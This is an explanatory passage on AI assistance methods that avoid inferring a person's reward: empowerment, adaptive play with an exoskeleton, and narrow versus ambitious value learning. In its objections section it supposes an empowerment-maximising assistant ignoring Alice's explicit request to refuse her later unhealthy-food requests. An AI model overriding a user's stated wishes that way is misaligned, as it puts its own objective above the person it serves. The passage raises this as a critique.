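If Nora presses each of the two buttons on her drinks machine half the time and it never jams, her empowerment is 1 bit. If the machine jams one time in ten, her empowerment falls to 0.9 bits. If both buttons deliver tea, her empowerment is zero, because her choice makes no difference. The robot can therefore help by fixing the jam, whichever drink she likes.

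*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) shows that empowerment provides a lower bound on the square of a person's expected reward. The bound holds if her choices follow a maximum-entropy model, her reward function is equally likely to be any of those in a standard range, and she gives enough weight to the distant future. Raising her empowerment therefore raises a guaranteed minimum, but her actual reward could still fall.

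The assumption of equal likelihood matters a great deal. Suppose a machine can hold either eight herbal teas, or coffee and one of those teas. If each of the nine drinks is equally likely to be Nora's favourite, the eight teas include it with probability 8/9 and the other selection with probability 2/9. The eight teas also give her 3 bits of empowerment instead of 1. But if she drinks only coffee, the eight teas are useless to her. The method avoids inferring her reward by assuming the robot has no information about her preferences, even if it has watched her drink coffee for a year.

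*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to programming assistants. It reports training Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on 4,138 examples based on Python solutions from the competition site Codeforces. In tests where another language model played the programmer, the empowerment method beat every baseline on Pass@1, the share of problems solved at the first attempt. This is encouraging, but the tests don't address the main objection to empowerment, because competition problems have a clear goal and being better able to solve them rarely hurts anybody.

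One objection to maximising empowerment is that more power to act isn't always good. Alice wanted fewer options when she asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, but an assistant that maximised her empowerment would have a reason to ignore that request. A parent who locks the medicine cabinet reduces a toddler's empowerment for good reason. Power can also come at other people's expense. If the robot gives Nora sole control of the heating, Omar and Priya lose theirs. The designer could add up everyone's empowerment, but would then have to decide how much each person's control counts, which is much like deciding how to weight their preferences.

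### Finding the best outcome without seeing the objective

Another approach assumes the person has an objective but never tries to infer it. *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) studies a helper that observes only the person's actions, without access to her costs or any statement of her preferences. One intended use is an exoskeleton that makes walking easier without measuring how much energy its wearer uses.

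The helper commits to a rule that links its action to the person's, and gives her time to adapt. It then tries another rule, starting from where she settled. Under the new rule, the helper repeats its previous action if she repeats hers, so she can always return to where she was. She therefore moves only if doing so leaves her better off.

Suppose an exoskeleton's push is 8 units from the ideal, while its wearer's stride is already ideal. Let h and m be the distances of her stride and its push from their ideals, and let her effort be ½h² + ½m², which starts at 32. The exoskeleton can measure how far her stride and its push each move, but not where their ideals are.

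1. The helper changes its push by one unit for every unit she changes her stride, so m = 8 + h. Her effort is lowest at h = −4, which brings the push to 4 units from the ideal.
2. The helper holds its push there, and she returns to her best stride. Her effort is now 8.
3. They repeat both steps, and her effort falls to 2, then to 0.5, and so on.

She does the searching, because she can feel the effort, and the helper only chooses which combinations she can try.

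In a poster on the same work, Isa (2026) gives three conditions for this to succeed. The cost must change smoothly. It must satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which means that the slope is steep enough wherever the cost is above its minimum, so the pair can't get stuck in a place that only looks best from nearby. Finally, the helper's rules must line up well enough with directions that lower the cost. The guarantee is then

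E[f(zₖ) − f*] ≤ ρᵏ × (f(z₀) − f*) + ε,

where f is the cost, f* is its minimum, zₖ is the pair's actions after k rounds and ρ is between 0 and 1. In the exoskeleton example, ρ is ¼. The last term, ε, is zero if the person adapts without randomness. Otherwise, the pair may hover slightly above the minimum. A helper that responds more strongly to her movements makes faster progress, but also amplifies the noise.

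In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) tested an earlier version with 140 people recruited online. Each participant moved a mouse to keep a circle as small as possible, while the helper controlled other inputs that also affected its size. Eighty people played a version with one input for each player, starting from eight different points, and 20 people played each of three harder versions. Within ten rounds, the helper's estimates moved consistently towards the best combination, much as simulations had predicted.

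The experimenters chose what the circle's size depended on, so they knew what participants were trying to minimise. They acknowledge this as a key limitation, because outside the laboratory there may be nobody who knows what people are really trying to minimise. The method also assumes that people settle on what is best for them. If a walker has a bad habit she never corrects, the helper will adapt to the habit.

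Adaptive play also needs repetition and tolerable mistakes. An exoskeleton can try several pushes in a few minutes, but the robot can't experiment with shredding Nora's letters, because it can't restore them. The helper also learns only where the best combination is, so it would have to start again if the exoskeleton's wearer began walking uphill and the best push changed. A learned reward might transfer to the new conditions if it was the right one.

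### One task or a whole life

Paul Christiano distinguished narrow value learning, which infers what someone wants in a particular task, from ambitious value learning, which tries to learn everything they value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks, provided the system's reach is also limited. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they are usually willing to trade quality against cost, or time against comfort, so a single reward function may represent their preferences well enough.

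Their argument that no single scale can cover all of a person's values therefore applies only to ambitious value learning. The worry that an assistant will steer Nora towards easier requests also applies only there, because a system confined to one kind of request has no other kind to steer her towards. Preferential gaps also mostly cause trouble for ambitious value learning, though they can appear in a narrow task that involves a hard choice, such as picking a job.

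The other arguments apply to both. A delivery robot needs norms about other people's safety even if it only learns how fast Nora wants her parcels. It can also misread her reasons if the task changes. Giving Nora more control over a single thermostat can still take control away from Omar. Adaptive play is narrow because it looks for the best joint behaviour in one repeated task. Empowerment has a wider scope, but choosing which outcomes to count still depends on a view of what matters to people.

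General-purpose assistants make it harder to separate the two kinds of learning. Nora may ask the same chatbot for a shopping list in the morning and for advice about the two jobs that evening. A reward model trained on shopping lists would also give the jobs scores, even though she has no ranking of them.
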